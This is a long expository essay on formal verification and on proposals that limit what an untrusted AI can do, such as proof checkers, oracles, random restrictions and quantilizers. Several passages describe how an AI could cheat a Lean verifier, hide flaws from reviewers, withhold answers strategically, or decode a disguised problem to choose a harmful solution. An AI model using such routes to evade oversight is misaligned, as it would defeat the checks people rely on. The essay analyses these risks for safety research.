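Two formal-methods specialists have bet $256 on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will get past Lean's defences and reviewers. The yes side wins if, within a year, somebody posts an AI-generated Lean proof of an apparently significant result, the proof passes Comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it, and its flaw takes at least 48 hours to find. The flaw can be an exploited bug or a subtly wrong statement.

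The specialist who expects this argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train models on Lean, because it can grade proofs automatically, and that reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. A model trained until it can defeat both the kernel and the company's monitoring could probably fool many human reviewers too. Experience in computer security also suggests that attackers will find routes nobody thought to defend. For instance, a program using the Rowhammer attack exploits the physics of memory chips to change data it has no permission to touch.

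The other specialist reviews Lean code professionally and agrees that more bugs will turn up and that AI models will exploit some of them. The two disagree about how long an exploit would stay hidden. Reviewers can load the exported proof into a fresh copy of Lean, where it cannot run any code of its own, and examine it in many ways. If someone writes the malformed type from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean reports an error before the kernel checks it. Code that tampers with Lean also has to call unusual functions, which a text search can often find. The reviewer concedes that a small exploit would be much harder to spot in a proof of a hundred million lines, and that this argument barely applies to wrong statements.

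Wrong statements seem the more likely way for the affirmative side to win. An exploit leaves something malformed that a tool might detect, but a wrong definition can be valid Lean. Finding it takes someone who knows the intended mathematics, and the mistake in problem 75 shows that even the person who posed a question can get it wrong.

### Large proofs that passed

The bet concerns proofs far too long for anyone to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture is about 500,000 lines long and took people about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, which its AI had generated in 11 days. Buzzard ran out of memory trying to compile it and would not vouch for it until it compiled on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Xena's *FLT* (2026) notes that the proof completed a well-known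 list of 100 theorems to formalize.

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, released on November 20, 2026, is longer still, at 17 million lines. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib already contained the statement, which experts had reviewed: if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. Volunteers put this statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

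*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the proof used only the three standard axioms. Nanoda accepted the exported proof in 28 minutes, and con-leche accepted it in just over three. Lean4lean accepted every module, though five needed a higher limit on the number of steps. Older versions of con-leche and con-ron gave no verdict on the proof because they didn't support one of its data types. Con-ron had accepted the proof by the time of the certification.

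Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, a tool from the company whose model had helped write the proof. But dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof, so the result does not depend on that tool.

Reviewing the statement was easy in this case because it is short and uses only Mathlib's definitions. A system from the company Axiom also proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but the statement of that theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left a group off the list, the statement would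 be false, and a sound checker would reject any proof of it. But if a faulty definition made the list too broad, the statement would still be true and might be easier to prove, and no checker would detect the mistake.

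## How far a proof limits side effects

A proof about a program can establish not only what the program will do but also what it will leave unchanged, including things nobody thought to mention. Most other remedies for omitted properties require someone to think of the property first.

### The frame rule

Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, is a system for proving facts about programs that change memory. Its basic statement, {P} C {Q}, means that if memory fits the description P when the program C starts, then C uses only the memory that P describes, plus any it allocates, and memory fits Q if C finishes.

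Write p ↦ 3 for "the memory cell at address p holds 3". A program that adds 1 to that cell satisfies

{p ↦ 3} add 1 to cell p {p ↦ 4}

Suppose a second cell, q, holds 7. The symbol ∗ joins descriptions of two separate parts of memory, so p ↦ 3 ∗ q ↦ 7 also says that p and q are different cells. The frame rule is

from {P} C {Q}, conclude {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

With q ↦ 7 as R, it gives

{p ↦ 3 ∗ q ↦ 7} add 1 to cell p {p ↦ 4 ∗ q ↦ 7}

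so q still holds 7 afterwards. (The original rule also requires that C not assign a new value to any variable that R mentions.)

The rule works because the first statement excludes access to other cells. If the program also wrote to q, nobody could prove that statement, because p ↦ 3 gives no access to q. R can describe any amount of memory, including the data of programs written after C was verified. In the basic version of the logic, even reading a cell requires access, so the program cannot copy a secret from elsewhere in memory.

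Every proof in separation logic therefore includes a frame condition, which the scoring method of Misu and colleagues did not check.

### Effect types

Files and networks are outside the memory that the frame rule describes, but a programming language can use types to control access to them. In Haskell, a function of type `[Int] -> [Int]` takes a list of integers and returns another. It is "pure", meaning it cannot write a file or use a network. A function that does either must have `IO` in its type, as in `[Int] -> IO [Int]`, and a pure function cannot run it.

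In Haskell, a sorting program that sent a copy of its list to a remote server would need a type that allows side effects. A compiler told to expect a pure function would reject it, without anyone having to search for a proof. Haskell has features that let a programmer hide an effect inside a pure function, but a restricted mode of the language bans them. Some other languages track each kind of effect separately. In Koka, for example, a function's type can show that the function may print to the screen but cannot run forever.

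Neither method limits running time or memory use by default. A program that provably touches only p can still loop forever, and a pure Haskell function can use up all of a machine's memory. Researchers have extended separation logic to cover both running time and memory use. But every such guarantee applies to a mathematical model of the machine, and the real machine may behave differently.

### What seL4's proofs assume

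seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets a formal specification, and for some processors they extended the proof to the machine code, so users there don't have to trust the compiler. According to seL4, the proofs rule out whole classes of error, including buffer overflows, null pointer dereferences and undefined behaviour. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

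The developers also publish what the proofs take for granted, in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- |
| The assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct | A mistake in entering or leaving the kernel |
| The hardware works as modelled, within its operating conditions | A faulty chip, tampering, or a cosmic ray that changes a bit |
| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly | The processor uses outdated data or the wrong address |
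| About 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a valid state | The kernel starts from a state the proof does not cover |
| Devices with direct access to memory behave properly | A faulty driver makes a device overwrite the kernel |
| The hardware model includes every channel that can carry information | A program learns a secret by timing another program |

Each row lists a documented dependence on the surroundings. Thompson had to heat and cool the evolved tone circuit to discover that it depended on temperature, whereas seL4's users know in advance that its proofs apply only within the chip's operating conditions.

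The developers know that the last assumption is false. They proved a form of noninterference, but only for an observer who cannot measure hardware timing precisely. The proof that programs cannot alter each other's data does not need this assumption.

### Spectre and Rowhammer

Two well-known attacks exploit behaviour beneath the model in which people usually prove programs correct.

Spectre, an attack that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exploits the way processors save time by predicting how a test will come out and starting on the next instructions before the test finishes. Suppose a program checks that a position lies inside an array before reading it. The processor may predict that the check will succeed and read beyond the array. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, so registers and memory end up as the program's logic requires. But the read also changes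 the cache, a small, fast store for recently used data, and an attacker can sometimes work out a secret by timing later reads. A proof that the program never reads outside the array is still valid in a model of the processor that leaves out prediction and the cache.

Rowhammer affects memory chips that store bits as electric charge in rows of cells. Accessing one row many times rapidly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits. Researchers described the effect in 2014, and in 2015 Google researchers used it to take control of a Linux machine. On a vulnerable chip, a program with a correct proof that it touches only p might change q by reading p repeatedly. The frame rule still follows from its assumptions, but the assumption that separate cells do not affect each other is false for that chip.

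To counter timing attacks, *Time Protection* (2018) proposes that operating systems isolate programs in time as they already isolate them in memory, by having them share as little hardware as possible. The proposal includes a version of seL4, and researchers are now extending the kernel's proofs to cover it. Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, works on one step, which is to show that the C code touches only addresses in its assigned partition. Software cannot provide all of this isolation alone, because some x86 and ARM processors offer no way to clear every piece of internal state that one program leaves behind for the next.

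### Testing verified software

If proofs work as intended, heavy testing should find faults only outside the parts they cover. Two tests, 15 years apart, give a good idea of whether this is true.

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs. Each program must have a single correct output, so Csmith avoids all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 C standard. Yang and colleagues compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If the output from one compiler's version differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code for a valid program.

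One of the 11 was CompCert, the verified compiler. Its code for PowerPC processors gave the wrong answer for `-1 <= (1 && x)`, which is always true because the right-hand side is 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which processes the source code before the verified passes. Two more came from the formal description of the PowerPC, which did not limit a number that must fit into 16 bits in the real instruction. CompCert once used −44,432, which does not fit, and the next tool in the chain rejected the instruction.

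Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert with Csmith and found no wrong-code bugs in its verified optimization passes. Csmith had found such bugs in the equivalent part of every other compiler they tested, so the proofs are the most likely explanation.

A comment on *Trust, But Verify* reports that when CompCert later gained 64-bit integers, Csmith found cases in which the compiler stopped with an internal error instead of producing code. These failures do not violate CompCert's correctness theorem, which covers only the code the compiler produces.

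The second test used lean-zip, a version of the compression library zlib that AI agents wrote and verified in Lean. Its main theorem is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original (de Moura, 2026, in *Lean*). This theorem alone would not rule out a program that returned its input unchanged. It also doesn't cover files that the compressor did not produce, which is what an attacker would supply. Lean-zip also has proofs about its compression format.

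*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude attacked the library over a weekend in April 2026. The experimenter first removed the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead Claude to give up. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed in huge numbers of altered inputs, for about 19 hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory fault in the verified code, but they found two bugs elsewhere.

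One bug was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes. It computes this sum as a 64-bit number, which cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1, so if n is already 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes for a read that may supply far more, and the excess overwrites other memory. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

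The other was in the ZIP archive reader, which nobody had proved anything about. It used the size given in the file's header without checking it. A 156-byte file whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Verification is very effective where people apply it, and attackers can concentrate on everything else. But lean-zip's clean record is weaker evidence for its compression theorem's effect than it may seem, because Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in code with no theorems, and the archive reader had no memory fault of its own either. CompCert is better evidence for proofs, because Csmith tested for wrong results, which CompCert's theorem rules out.

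### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar guarantees for what an AI does to the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI meets the specification in that model

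The world model lets the specification refer to outcomes, such as whether a person gets hurt. Without it, the specification could only relate inputs to outputs.

The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose a proof shows that a plan is safe for n steps, and the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step. The plan is then safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Nobody can predict people precisely, so the model can allow a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must then show that the plan is safe for all of them.

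Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A black-box simulator trained on data ranks low, a causal model that human experts have fully checked ranks higher, and a model verified against the laws of physics ranks higher still. They also rank specifications, and the top level is one that "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts".

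The definition of guaranteed safe AI requires the world model to cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, but effects that the specification leaves out are unrestricted. Under the frame rule in separation logic, by contrast, a program cannot change what its description leaves out. The rule relies on memory having separate cells, which a program must have access to before it can change them. The physical world has no such division, so running a factory also uses water, warms a river and changes local wages, whether or not anyone included these effects in the model.

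Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove something false or do what is provably impossible. Finding a proof may take enormous intelligence, but a checker for one system of mathematics needs only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept work from an AI they do not trust if it supplies a proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro's plan relies on "proof-carrying code", software that comes with a proof that it meets a specification. Hardware such as graphics processors, drones and DNA synthesis machines would run only this kind of code. AI models would discover algorithms and write them out as verified programs, and people would run those programs instead of the models. Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: finding the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving it correct. They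 want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. Both have since become much easier, as lean-zip and the Riemann proof show. Contracts like Cowbell Packing's went wrong in the specification, and better proof search does nothing to fix that.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols and that no complete set of symbolic rules exists for biology or human behaviour. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Dickson points out that the verification ruled out certain design errors but guaranteed nothing about the descent, or even that all the computer's transistors worked.

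Dickson adds that the most worrying threats are the hardest to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate a human body in detail, and nobody could measure the body's starting state well enough. A map of one cubic millimetre of human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a perfect proof about a machine, a buyer would need intrusive and repeated inspections to know that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

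Martinez Suñe replies that the approach does not require a zero failure rate, because the specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, argues that a model can be reliable without being precise. For example, a model can correctly bound a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. Such a model is a "sound overapproximation", meaning it allows everything that can happen and perhaps some things that cannot.

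Ammann suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. If none can, the virus cannot infect people, and this can be established without simulating a human body. Like most cautious models, the test would wrongly reject some acceptable cases, including some useful gene therapies. It also covers only human infection, so a virus that destroys crops would pass.

Omohundro's version avoids the prediction. A biosafety board approves a list of DNA sequences, and the synthesis machine must provably make nothing else. This is much easier to prove, but the board now has to judge what is harmful.

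Ammann also proposes monitoring a system while it runs. A cautious backup controller would take over if the observations no longer matched the model, or if the main controller was about to enter a state from which the backup could not recover. The main controller would then need a guarantee covering only the next few steps.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper, calls the programme "vaporware" and says that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. His objection to monitoring seems wrong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring checks whether it is. Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone can build overapproximations loose enough to be true and tight enough to be useful. Another critic asked what an overapproximation of human psychology would look like. Ammann concedes that the approach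 does not suit chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do, and recommends it for well-understood systems such as electricity grids and supply chains.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, then accurate world models must be possible. But a model accurate enough to predict that one plan will work may not be accurate enough for a guarantee, which has to cover every plan the AI might choose. Their stronger argument is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and theirs at least makes them explicit.

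### What researchers have built

The largest project is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government research agency. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced a "gatekeeper" AI that would keep other AI systems within agreed limits in tasks such as balancing electricity grids and optimizing clinical trials.

ARIA has since changed the plan. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, Ammann, now its director, writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialized models to general tools for modelling and proof. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, it also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and focused its applications work mainly on cybersecurity. ARIA says it changed course because AI advanced faster than expected and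 powerful models became openly available without any gatekeeper. The change postpones the main test of whether anyone can model physical systems, but it doesn't show that doing so is impossible.

There has been more progress in software. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI models given only a specification produced verified code for 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Tegmark also announced a plan to verify the messaging app Signal. Lean FRO (2026), the organization that develops Lean, describes this as a joint project with Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* describes proofs that Signal's engineers already maintain as they change their code. The proofs cover the core of one new component, and Cryspen says verifying the whole codebase is "still some distance away".

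Other researchers verify the software layer between an AI and everything else. *Containment Verification* (2026) treats the AI as a procedure that might return any action and proves that the layer enforces a safety rule in every case. The proof therefore holds however capable or hostile the AI is, but only for rules about actions the layer controls.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that, where danger depends on what a program computes, no algorithm can block every dangerous program and allow every safe one. It also proves that no finite list of banned programs can be complete. Despite the title, a filter can still block every dangerous program if it also blocks some safe ones. Examples include a machine that makes only approved DNA sequences and a computer that runs only code with a proof.

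*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools. Before a tool carries out a request that affects a protected system, the agent must supply a proof that the request obeys an agreed contract. The guarantee assumes that the model includes every relevant change during execution, including changes from outside. This is easier to ensure when fewer people and programs can reach the protected system, so the design depends on restricting access. Restricting access makes the system more like memory under the frame rule, where a program cannot change what it cannot reach.

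## Limiting an AI's choice among checkable answers

Restricting an AI's access to tools does not affect how it picks among several answers that would all pass the check. *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment*, an essay on an online forum, proposes removing that choice by asking only questions that have one right answer, and only where people can tell whether the AI has given it. The essay distinguishes the danger that an AI might exploit a security hole and do things its designers meant to rule out from the danger that it might stay within its limits and give an answer that leads to harm. It regards the first as an extremely hard but familiar engineering problem. The proposal addresses the second, which nobody knows how to solve by making an AI give only the responses people want.

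### A theorem oracle

In the essay's first design, people give the AI a mathematical statement, and it returns a proof, a disproof or nothing. A proof checker examines the result and hides it. People see only "proved", "disproved" or "gave up". If the axioms are consistent, no statement has both a proof and a disproof, so the AI can either settle the question correctly or give up. To stop it from giving up whenever that suits it, people shut it down if it does so more than 1% of the time. (All this assumes a checker without bugs like those in Lean's kernel.)

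The 1% allowance still leaves the AI some choice, which we can measure in bits. An AI that can give any of N acceptable answers has log₂ N bits of choice, so eight acceptable answers give it 3 bits. If it can settle all of 1,000 questions but may give up on 10, it can pick those 10 in about 2.6 × 10²³ ways, which is 78 bits. That is as much information as nearly twelve freely chosen keyboard characters. Small changes to the set-up make a large difference:

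| Situation | Choice in bits |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 questions, giving up on 10 by choice | 78 |
| The same, but 4 of the 10 are real failures | 50 |
| 1,000 questions, only 100 of which the AI can settle, and no limit on giving up | 100 |
| 1,000,000 questions, giving up on 10,000 by choice | 80,800 |
| 1,000 questions, with each answer arriving in any one of eight seconds | 3,000 more |
| One 80-character comment in a proof that people can read | 526 |

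The last row shows why the proof has to stay hidden. The AI's choice of when to answer is easy to overlook, and people can remove it by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

The 1% rule also works only for questions that the AI can nearly always settle. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model solved under 10% of the problems it received when it produced its 722 mathematics papers. The rule would have shut that model down at once. Without the rule, the AI could withhold any solution it found, and people would assume it had failed to find one.

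Counting bits measures how much the AI can choose but not how much the choice matters. Suppose a company asks whether each of two reactor designs can ever overheat, and builds whichever one the AI proves safe. If both are safe, the AI can choose which one the company builds by answering "gave up" on the other. The author accepts that an AI might in theory use its allowance to gain power, but thinks that if so little were enough, "we never really had a chance anyway".

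*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) instead proposes estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing only shorter answers. But several short answers can combine into a harmful message. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. They could ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before running the second AI. Otherwise, the two AIs might give halves that are harmless alone but dangerous together. The same problem arises with a single AI that maximizes its total reward over many questions, such as the 1,000 questions above.

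Their other design allows answers of any length but removes the AI's reason to misuse them. In a small, random share of cases, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system grades it and rewards the AI. In all other cases, the AI gets no reward and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. An AI that cares only about its reward therefore gains nothing by influencing its readers. Checkable questions are easy to grade because the automatic system can check the answers immediately. But the design depends on the AI caring only about its reward, while limiting the AI's choice of answers does not.

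### Search problems with many valid answers

The author considers the theorem oracle far too inefficient, because it gets only one bit per question from a superhuman AI. The essay's second design solves search problems.

A problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For example, if someone claims that 8,633 has a factor between 2 and 100 and offers 89 as evidence, anyone can check it by dividing. FNP is the class of search problems where the task is to produce such evidence. Some of these problems have only one right answer, such as finding the prime factors of 8,633, which are 89 and 97.

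Some problems in FNP are "complete", meaning that every other FNP problem translates into them. An AI that solved one complete problem could therefore plan routes, fill in schedules and write programs with proofs. The author would like a complete problem that always has at most one right answer, but doesn't know of any. Finding one would be a major discovery because it would settle an open question in complexity theory, by showing that every NP problem has a version in which each "yes" has exactly one piece of evidence.

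Without such a problem, the AI can again choose among answers that pass the check. In the essay's example, a user asks for a program that sorts a list and a proof that it sorts correctly. The AI supplies a program that sorts the list but also starts a nuclear war. The proof is valid, but an ordinary sorting program would have passed too, so the AI chose the harmful one.

People could make only one answer acceptable by asking for the first valid answer in some fixed order. A theorem oracle could reveal that answer bit by bit. For example, to find the smallest 64-bit input on which a program fails, a programmer could ask whether it fails on any input in the lower half of the range, then repeat the process on the half that contains the smallest failure. Each question has one right answer, so the AI's only choice is whether to give up. If it answers all 64 questions, the programmer knows the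 input.

Requiring an AI to give the first correct answer in a fixed order works when someone can prove that no earlier answer exists. For a sorting program, with programs ordered by length, that means proving that every shorter program fails. Massalin's superoptimizer found a four-instruction program that computes the sign of a number, and it could search all the shorter programs. But with a hundred candidate instructions, there are 10²⁰⁰ programs that are a hundred instructions long, which is too many to search.

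### Disguising the question

The essay instead proposes leaving the AI several valid answers and trying to keep it from knowing what any of them would do. The method turns each question into a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between some pairs. The task is to pair the nodes of one graph, G₁, with those of another, G₂, so that two nodes are linked in G₁ exactly when their partners are linked in G₂.

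Before asking the AI to match two graphs, people relabel both at random. Suppose G₁ has links 1–2 and 2–3, and G₂ has links A–B and A–C. Someone renames 1, 2 and 3 as x, z and y, and A, B and C as q, p and r. The AI sees x–z and z–y in one graph and q–p and q–r in the other. It answers that z matches q, x matches p and y matches r. Undoing the relabelling gives 2 with A, 1 with B and 3 with C, which is correct. Matching x with r and y with p would also have been valid, but the AI couldn't tell which of the two answers would pair 1 with B.

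The matching problem the essay defines is graph isomorphism, though the essay calls it graph homomorphism and says it is complete. Nobody has shown that graph isomorphism is NP-complete. If it were, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly hard problem classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

A second argument that graph isomorphism is not NP-complete has lost much of its force. László Babai's algorithm solves graph isomorphism far faster than anyone could solve an NP-complete problem if the Exponential Time Hypothesis were true. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list when each condition involves at most three of them. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n)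 Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this in October with an algorithm formalized in Lean. Babai's algorithm is still much faster than the new one, so a proof that graph isomorphism is NP-complete would be a surprise, but the hypothesis no longer rules it out.

Nobody has proved that graph isomorphism isn't NP-complete, either. If P = NP, meaning every problem in NP can be solved in polynomial time, then nearly every problem in NP is NP-complete, including graph isomorphism. A proof that it isn't would therefore settle P versus NP, which was still open on 3 December according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). None of the 40 groups of results under theoretical computer science in Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, is about this question.

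The plan still works if people use true graph homomorphism, in which linked nodes must map to linked nodes but several nodes may map to the same one. Mapping a graph to a triangle amounts to colouring its nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour, which is NP-complete. Relabelling works as before, but the disguise matters more because a graph may have an enormous number of valid colourings. In an isomorphism problem, by contrast, two valid answers can differ only by a symmetry of the graph, so a graph with no symmetry has just one valid answer.

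Relabelling a graph leaves its structure visible, and the author describes how an AI could exploit this. If many of the questions contained a graph version of all of Wikipedia, the AI could notice the recurring pattern, decode it, and find an article about itself that describes a common test problem. When given that problem, the AI could recognise it, work out how people had relabelled it, and pick the solution that does harm once they undo the relabelling. A commenter on the essay adds that an AI that knows enough about the world could predict the original graphs, which would make relabelling pointless.

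The scheme therefore assumes an AI that has only ever seen scrambled graphs. The models that prove theorems and write verified code in 2026 learned from human text, so they already know a great deal about the world, and removing that knowledge would make them worse at the work. The author argues that translation does not make an easy problem hard, because any problem solvable in polynomial time stays that way. That is true of algorithms, but a model that solves a problem partly by recognising it would lose the clues it uses.

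The graphs would also be huge. The verified checker con-leche took just over three minutes to accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or about 180 billion steps at a billion steps a second. A standard translation of "find a proof that this checker accepts" needs at least one node per step.

The author says that if P ≠ NP, the same limit on solving such problems applies to every AI, but that many useful questions are easy cases of hard problems. Computational Complexity agrees that programs could work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP. October's breakthrough doesn't help in practice. OpenAI announced its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), but Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that its algorithm is plain exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer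 could store.

### Random constraints

Randomness can remove most of the valid answers instead of disguising them. In the 1980s Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani proved that a few random constraints will often leave exactly one solution to an NP problem. If each solution is a string of bits, a constraint picks some positions at random and uses a coin toss to decide whether the number of 1s in those positions must be even or odd. Each solution has a 1/2 chance of meeting one constraint and a 1/2ᵏ chance of meeting all k constraints.

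Suppose there are a million solutions and 21 constraints. Each solution has a 1 in 2²¹ chance of surviving, or about 1 in 2.1 million, so on average 0.48 solutions survive. Any two solutions survive independently of each other, so the chance of exactly one survivor is at least 0.48 × (1 − 0.48), or about 25%. Someone who doesn't know how many solutions there are can guess how many constraints to use, and for solutions n bits long the chance of leaving exactly one is still at least about 1 in 8n.

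The theorem is about how hard search is, and using it to control an AI is an extrapolation. That use would give the AI a problem with one right answer, without anyone having to prove that earlier answers fail. But many draws of the constraints leave no answer at all, so people would have to accept "none found" and try another draw. If 250 of 1,000 draws each leave a single answer, the AI could report "none found" until a draw leaves an answer that suits it. It would then be choosing among 250 random answers, which gives it about 8 bits of choice.

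*How to safely use an optimizer* proposes a milder restriction for this purpose. A random hash function gives every possible output a number from 1 to m, and people accept only adequate outputs with the number 1. They can check both conditions themselves. Suppose there are a billion adequate outputs, 1,000 of them dangerous, and m is a million. On average, about 1,000 adequate outputs will remain, including 0.001 dangerous ones.

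The chance that any dangerous output remains is at most the number of dangerous outputs divided by m, or 0.1%. The chance that no adequate output remains is at most m divided by the number of adequate outputs, also 0.1%. The AI's choice has shrunk from 30 bits to 10. The post's proof holds however intelligent the AI is. The task becomes harder, because only one adequate output in a million is now acceptable.

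These figures depend on how people count outputs. Suppose each program may include a 20-character comment. There are about 3.6 × 10³⁹ possible comments, so the 10³ dangerous programs become 3.6 × 10⁴² dangerous outputs, and a one-in-a-million restriction leaves 3.6 × 10³⁶ of them. An AI could keep the harmful program and change the comment until the hash met the restriction. To prevent this, people would have to remove everything that doesn't affect what the program does, or make m vastly larger.

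Nobody knows how many adequate or dangerous outputs exist in a real case. The author argues that a plan to take over the world is so hard to construct that dangerous outputs must be many orders of magnitude rarer than adequate ones, which leaves a wide range of suitable values for m. People could also estimate the number of adequate outputs from easier problems with known solutions. If they get no answer, they may be tempted to lower m, and an AI could withhold answers to make them lower it. With m at 1,000 in the example, we should expect one dangerous output to remain. The author suggests comparing several AIs, but acknowledges that all sufficiently capable ones might adopt the same strategy.

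### When ordinary answers are unsafe

The calculation assumes that dangerous outputs are rare. A commenter on the post disputes this, arguing that computer systems are insecure by default and that securing them takes deliberate work. In the commenter's example, people ask for a plan to cure cancer and get a long list of steps for running software on rented servers. They find nothing malicious in it, but it omits the step of setting a password on the databases. Within hours outsiders have copied the backups, including the AI itself, and soon thousands of people are running it without any safeguards. The AI did not plan this; it had no reason to consider passwords, and most adequate plans would have had a similar flaw.

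The author replies that the restriction is meant to remove the superintelligent opponent, and that ordinary leaks are much easier to defend against. One precaution would be to keep the machine that runs the AI off the internet and carry out the plan on a different machine. The author also accepts that people should not use the method for goals that most adequate outputs would achieve by setting the AI free.

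The commenter answers that even one bit of choice could matter. If two databases would serve equally well, an AI could always pick the one with a history of insecure default settings. Another commenter points out that the AI can't choose which bit it controls. When two outputs remain, it has to choose between two random plans, which may well use the same database.

Both points follow from the same arithmetic. If 1% of adequate plans have a certain flaw, about 10 of 1,000 surviving plans will have it, and the AI can pick one of those. If only one plan survives, the chance that it has the flaw is 1%. If half of all adequate plans have the flaw, that chance rises to 50%. Random restriction can reduce the risk to that of an ordinary adequate answer, but no lower. It is better suited to preventing sabotage that needs several rare conditions at once, such as a backdoor that depends on both a compiler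 bug and a timing fault in the hardware. The author also suggests this use.

### Quantilizers

If the AI may choose among all the adequate outputs that remain, the restriction does not determine how good the output will be. A quantilizer carries a little more risk but gives better results. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises it. The designer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. A q-quantilizer ranks these actions by their score and picks one at random from the top fraction q. If m in the hashing scheme is about equal to the number of adequate outputs, the scheme is roughly a quantilizer whose base distribution gives every output the same probability.

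The guarantee holds because limiting the pick to the top fraction q makes each action at most 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution.

Suppose one in a million of the actions a human trader might take would crash the market. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 10% of actions with the highest scores has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a crash. Picking from the top 1% raises that limit to 1 in 10,000. A maximizer would certainly cause a crash if one of the crash-causing actions had the highest score. The quantilizer's limits hold even if the scores are badly wrong. But if 2% of human actions were disastrous, the limit for the top 1% would be 200%, which is no protection because a probability can't exceed 100% anyway.

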